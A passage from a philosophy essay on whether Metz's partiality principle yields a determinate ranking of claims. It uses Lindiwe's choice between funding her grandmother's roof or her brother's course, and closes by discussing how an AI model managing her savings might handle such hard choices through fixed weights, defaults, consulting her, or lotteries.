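One can work out how far the problem extends without settling this dispute. On Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's model, which Wang adopts, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. In Lindiwe's case, several ways of weighting length against strength may be permissible, and someone who favours the vagueness explanation can treat them as different ways of making "stronger claim" precise.

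Suppose each relative's need scores 10. A weighting that emphasizes length multiplies the grandmother's need by 6 and the brother's by 4, and one that emphasizes strength does the reverse. The grandmother comes first by 60 to 40 under the first weighting, and the brother does by the same margin under the second. If the gutters raise her need to 10.5, she leads by 63 to 40 under the first and trails by 42 to 60 under the second, so the weightings still disagree. But if the roof were about to fall in and her need rose above 15, she would come first under both. If her need fell below about 6.7, her brother would. In this example, the ranking is therefore indeterminate only when her need is between those two scores.

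Within the gap, what Lindiwe may do depends on what justifies a choice. If an option must be at least as good as every alternative, she can't justify helping either relative. If it is enough that no alternative is better, as the economist Amartya Sen proposes, she may help either one. Metz's term "sufficient" reason fits Sen's view better.

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the way the options compare always permits a coin toss if the problem is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never if they are on a par. If Lindiwe's options are on a par, she should commit herself to one of them, for example by resolving to stand by the woman who raised her, and the commitment then gives her a reason to pay for the roof. On Metz's theory, her choice could also change later ones. Helping her brother finish his course would probably bring them closer, so he might have the stronger claim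 next time.

Some philosophers think Lindiwe shouldn't compare the options. Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, and thinks this person would ordinarily ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, not which is worth more. This suits Metz's view that different relationships call for different kinds of help, but Lindiwe's relatives both want the same money. Joseph Raz argues that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. If so, there would be something wrong with a granddaughter who multiplied her grandmother's need by 6, but Lindiwe doesn't have to do this, since the numbers are only a way for others to describe her reasons.

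### When small differences don't count

Parity isn't transitive. The roof with gutters is on a par with the course, and the course is on a par with the roof alone, yet the roof with gutters is better than the roof alone. These three comparisons don't form a cycle, because only one of them ranks one option above another.

A real cycle would arise if only large differences in closeness counted. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Metz says of moral status that "only large differences of degrees count". He doesn't say this about closeness, but the rule might seem sensible there too, since small differences in closeness wouldn't matter. Suppose closeness decides whenever two people differ in closeness by at least 4 points, and otherwise need decides. In a constructed example, three people want Lindiwe's help on her one free afternoon.

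| | Closeness | Need |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 9 | 1 |
| Cousin | 6 | 2 |
| Neighbour | 3 | 3 |

The cousin has a stronger claim than the aunt, because their closeness to Lindiwe differs by only 3 and the cousin's need is greater. The neighbour has a stronger claim than the cousin for the same reason. But the aunt has a stronger claim than the neighbour, because she is closer to Lindiwe by 6. So whomever Lindiwe helps, someone else has a stronger claim.

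She could deny that "has a stronger claim than" must be transitive, but she still wouldn't know whom to help. It is better to give up the threshold. Metz presumably wants a threshold for moral status so that sociable people don't have a higher status than shy ones. He has no such reason for closeness, since he thinks that people owe each other more the closer they are, and that even a nodding acquaintance with a crossing guard carries some weight. If Lindiwe instead multiplied closeness by need, the cousin would come first with 12, and the aunt and the neighbour would tie with 9.

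She could also sort people into fixed bands, much as Metz sorts beings into those with full, partial and no moral status. If everyone with a score of 5 or more counted as close, and close people always came first, the order would be cousin, aunt, neighbour. This order has no cycle, but someone who scored 4.9 and had far greater need would still come after someone who scored 5.

Giving every claim a single score prevents cycles, but it requires exact weights. Lindiwe can avoid cycles without exact weights if she ranks one person above another only when every permissible weighting does. If each weighting ranks the aunt above the cousin and the cousin above the neighbour, it also ranks the aunt above the neighbour. So Metz can avoid cycles if he accepts that the principle will leave some pairs of people unranked.

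Gaps in the ranking may even be useful when large numbers of people are involved. Suppose it is better to save ten people from losing their legs than to save one life, better still to save a thousand people from losing a hand, and so on, with slightly smaller harms to many more people each time. If every step is an improvement, transitivity implies that preventing enough missed buses is better than saving a life. Chang, discussing a similar argument about population size, suggests that two neighbouring options in such a series may be on a par, which would block this conclusion. But they would have to stay on a par however many people one added, and she admits that parity doesn't usually work like that.

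### Two advisers with the same facts

The principle is meant to give different verdicts to people with different ties, such as the daughter and the stranger's father in the rescue case. Disagreement about what Lindiwe herself should do is a different matter. Suppose she consults two advisers who know the same facts about her relatives. One stresses her years with her grandmother and recommends the roof, while the other stresses the care she and her brother have shown each other and recommends the course. If only one weighting is correct, at least one adviser has misapplied the principle, which could still be determinate even if nobody can prove which weighting is correct. If both weightings are permissible, each adviser is wrong only in insisting that Lindiwe must follow their advice.

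Wang notes that experts could all be certain that no single set of weights is correct. In that case, both advisers should tell Lindiwe that she may help either relative. The ranking would be incomplete even though the advisers fully agreed on it.

Metz objects that the Golden Rule is indeterminate. Lindiwe wants the roof when she imagines herself in her grandmother's place, and the course when she imagines herself in her brother's. The rule doesn't help her choose, but neither does Metz's principle, and choices like hers are common.

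Metz's principle does better in other cases. It requires a daughter to save her mother before a stranger, whereas following the Golden Rule and imagining herself in their places only reminds her that both want to live. His principle also identifies the considerations that Lindiwe's advisers should be discussing. Metz can therefore fairly say that a theory like his is more informative than the Golden Rule, but this falls well short of showing that it gives a determinate ranking.

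Metz's admission that he has "no algorithm" doesn't show that the principle fails to yield a determinate ranking, because a ranking can exist without an algorithm for finding it. Every chess position has a correct result if both sides play perfectly, although nobody has calculated it for most positions. Metz was discussing whether to redirect, or possibly kill, a predator to save other animals, when leaving it alone might keep an ecosystem stable and so sustain more lives. He attributes part of the difficulty to imperfect information, which better ecology could improve. More information wouldn't help Lindiwe's advisers, who already agree on the facts.

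### Utilitarianism and Ross's list of duties

Utilitarianism seems to offer an answer even in Lindiwe's case. If well-being can be measured on a single scale, each option gets a number, and any two options can be compared. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz notes that this appeals to programmers because it seems possible to code the theory. Gabriel (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that utilitarianism has much the same structure as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. He thinks it may be harder to guarantee that such a system respects rights.

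The drawback of utilitarianism is that it has no partial duties. Lindiwe would have to ignore who raised her, and she would probably have to spend the money on a stranger who needed it more than either relative.

Giving up partial duties doesn't by itself make a ranking complete, since one stranger's roof and another's course could be just as hard to compare. Utilitarians also need a single scale, and they may lose it if they agree with John Stuart Mill that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. A complete ranking doesn't have to be impartial, either. Lindiwe could multiply her relatives' well-being by fixed numbers and maximize the total, but Metz doesn't supply those numbers, and without a separate restriction, this method could require her to harm innocent people.

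Unlike the utilitarians, the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not harming others, and left people to judge which is weightiest in a particular case. Lindiwe would have to judge whether her gratitude to her grandmother outweighs the good she could do her brother. Metz has an advantage over Ross because he offers a single value that explains why such things matter and helps decide what belongs on the list. But Lindiwe still has to weigh length, identity, solidarity and need, so in this respect Metz is closer to Ross than to the utilitarians.

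### Acting where the ranking runs out

Sometimes nobody is available to exercise judgement. Suppose Lindiwe is in hospital, and an AI assistant manages her savings with instructions to spend up to 10,000 rand on her family's needs. Her grandmother and her brother both ask for the money on the same day.

The assistant first has to recognize that this is a hard choice. Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. Simpler methods don't work. The assistant could list every option that no alternative beats in all respects, but Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list. It could also check whether its probabilities are evenly split, but an even split might mean that the options are equal or that the assistant lacks information.

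Wang doubts that language models make choices at all, since they predict text instead of weighing real options. This is hard to accept when an assistant, by paying a roofer, has settled which of Lindiwe's relatives gets the money, even if its internal workings are unlike her deliberation.

#### Fixed weights

The assistant could give length, strength and need fixed weights, which would specify how much of one factor offsets another, as Metz's principle does not. Engineers often weight factors in a similar way. For example, the software that plans a self-driving car's path usually combines safety, comfort and progress into one score, but according to Wang, nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement.

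Wang also describes a study that made the choice of weights more visible. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Each policy ranked all the patients once its numbers were fixed, but the researchers left policymakers to choose among the policies that no other policy beat on every measure.

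Fixed weights would make the assistant predictable, and Lindiwe could inspect them. But *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that anyone who tries to put such different values on one scale must weight them arbitrarily, switch inconsistently between orderings, or leave some values out.

Learning the weights from Lindiwe's past choices wouldn't solve the problem. If she once helped her grandmother before her brother, the record wouldn't show whether she thought her grandmother's claim stronger, picked arbitrarily, or made up her mind only by deliberating. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people who supply preference data for AI systems, who generally have to choose one option, should be able to report that two options are incomparable. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish this from indifference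 or uncertainty. They could at least answer a simpler question, such as whether free gutter cleaning would settle the matter, though a "no" wouldn't show whether the explanation was parity, incomparability or vagueness.

#### Defaults

A default gives the assistant a starting point that someone can still change. Lindiwe might tell the assistant to put grandparents first, or to keep the money until she wakes up. Metz's household robot puts the owner's mother before a visitor by default, but "family first" doesn't help when both people are family. Waiting also affects the outcome, because her brother could lose his place on the course.

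#### Asking a person

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says AI systems should learn to recognize hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to an option. She is developing this approach with a government-backed grant for AI safety, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. Asking Lindiwe brings in her authority over her own money, and she may also make a commitment that gives her a new reason to choose one option. This fits Metz's view of machines as tools. The assistant couldn't substitute its own commitment for Lindiwe's, because it has no grandmother.

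But a self-driving car can't consult its passenger about every hard choice, because, as Wang notes, this would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could be dangerous. It may also be unclear whom to ask. Lindiwe is the obvious person here, but if the money belonged to a whole town, the residents would have different interests and amounts of power. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that resolving a hard choice between such people is inherently political.

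#### Lotteries

A lottery gives each relative an equal chance without the assistant having to invent weights. Metz accepts lotteries for choosing between equally qualified job candidates, though Chang would object to a lottery if the options were on a par.

The same problem can arise in choosing between lotteries, as a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose two lotteries depend on the same coin toss. The first pays for the roof with free gutter cleaning on heads and the course with free textbooks on tails. The second pays for the course alone on heads and the roof alone on tails. The first lottery seems better because it guarantees something extra. Yet if the coin lands heads, the roof with gutter cleaning isn't better than the course, and if it lands tails, the course with textbooks isn't better than the roof. Hare would choose the first lottery, but philosophers disagree about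 whether there is a reason to.

Repeated lotteries can also leave people worse off. Suppose the first draw selects the full roof repair. Before the assistant pays, it draws again and switches to the course. A third draw selects the roof, but by then the roofer has time only for a slightly smaller repair. Each switch was to an option no worse than the one before, yet Lindiwe's grandmother ends up with less than the first draw would have given her. On Broome's solution, anyone who picks the course over the full repair has also rejected any smaller repair. The assistant should therefore record its choice and stay with the course unless Lindiwe disowns that decision.
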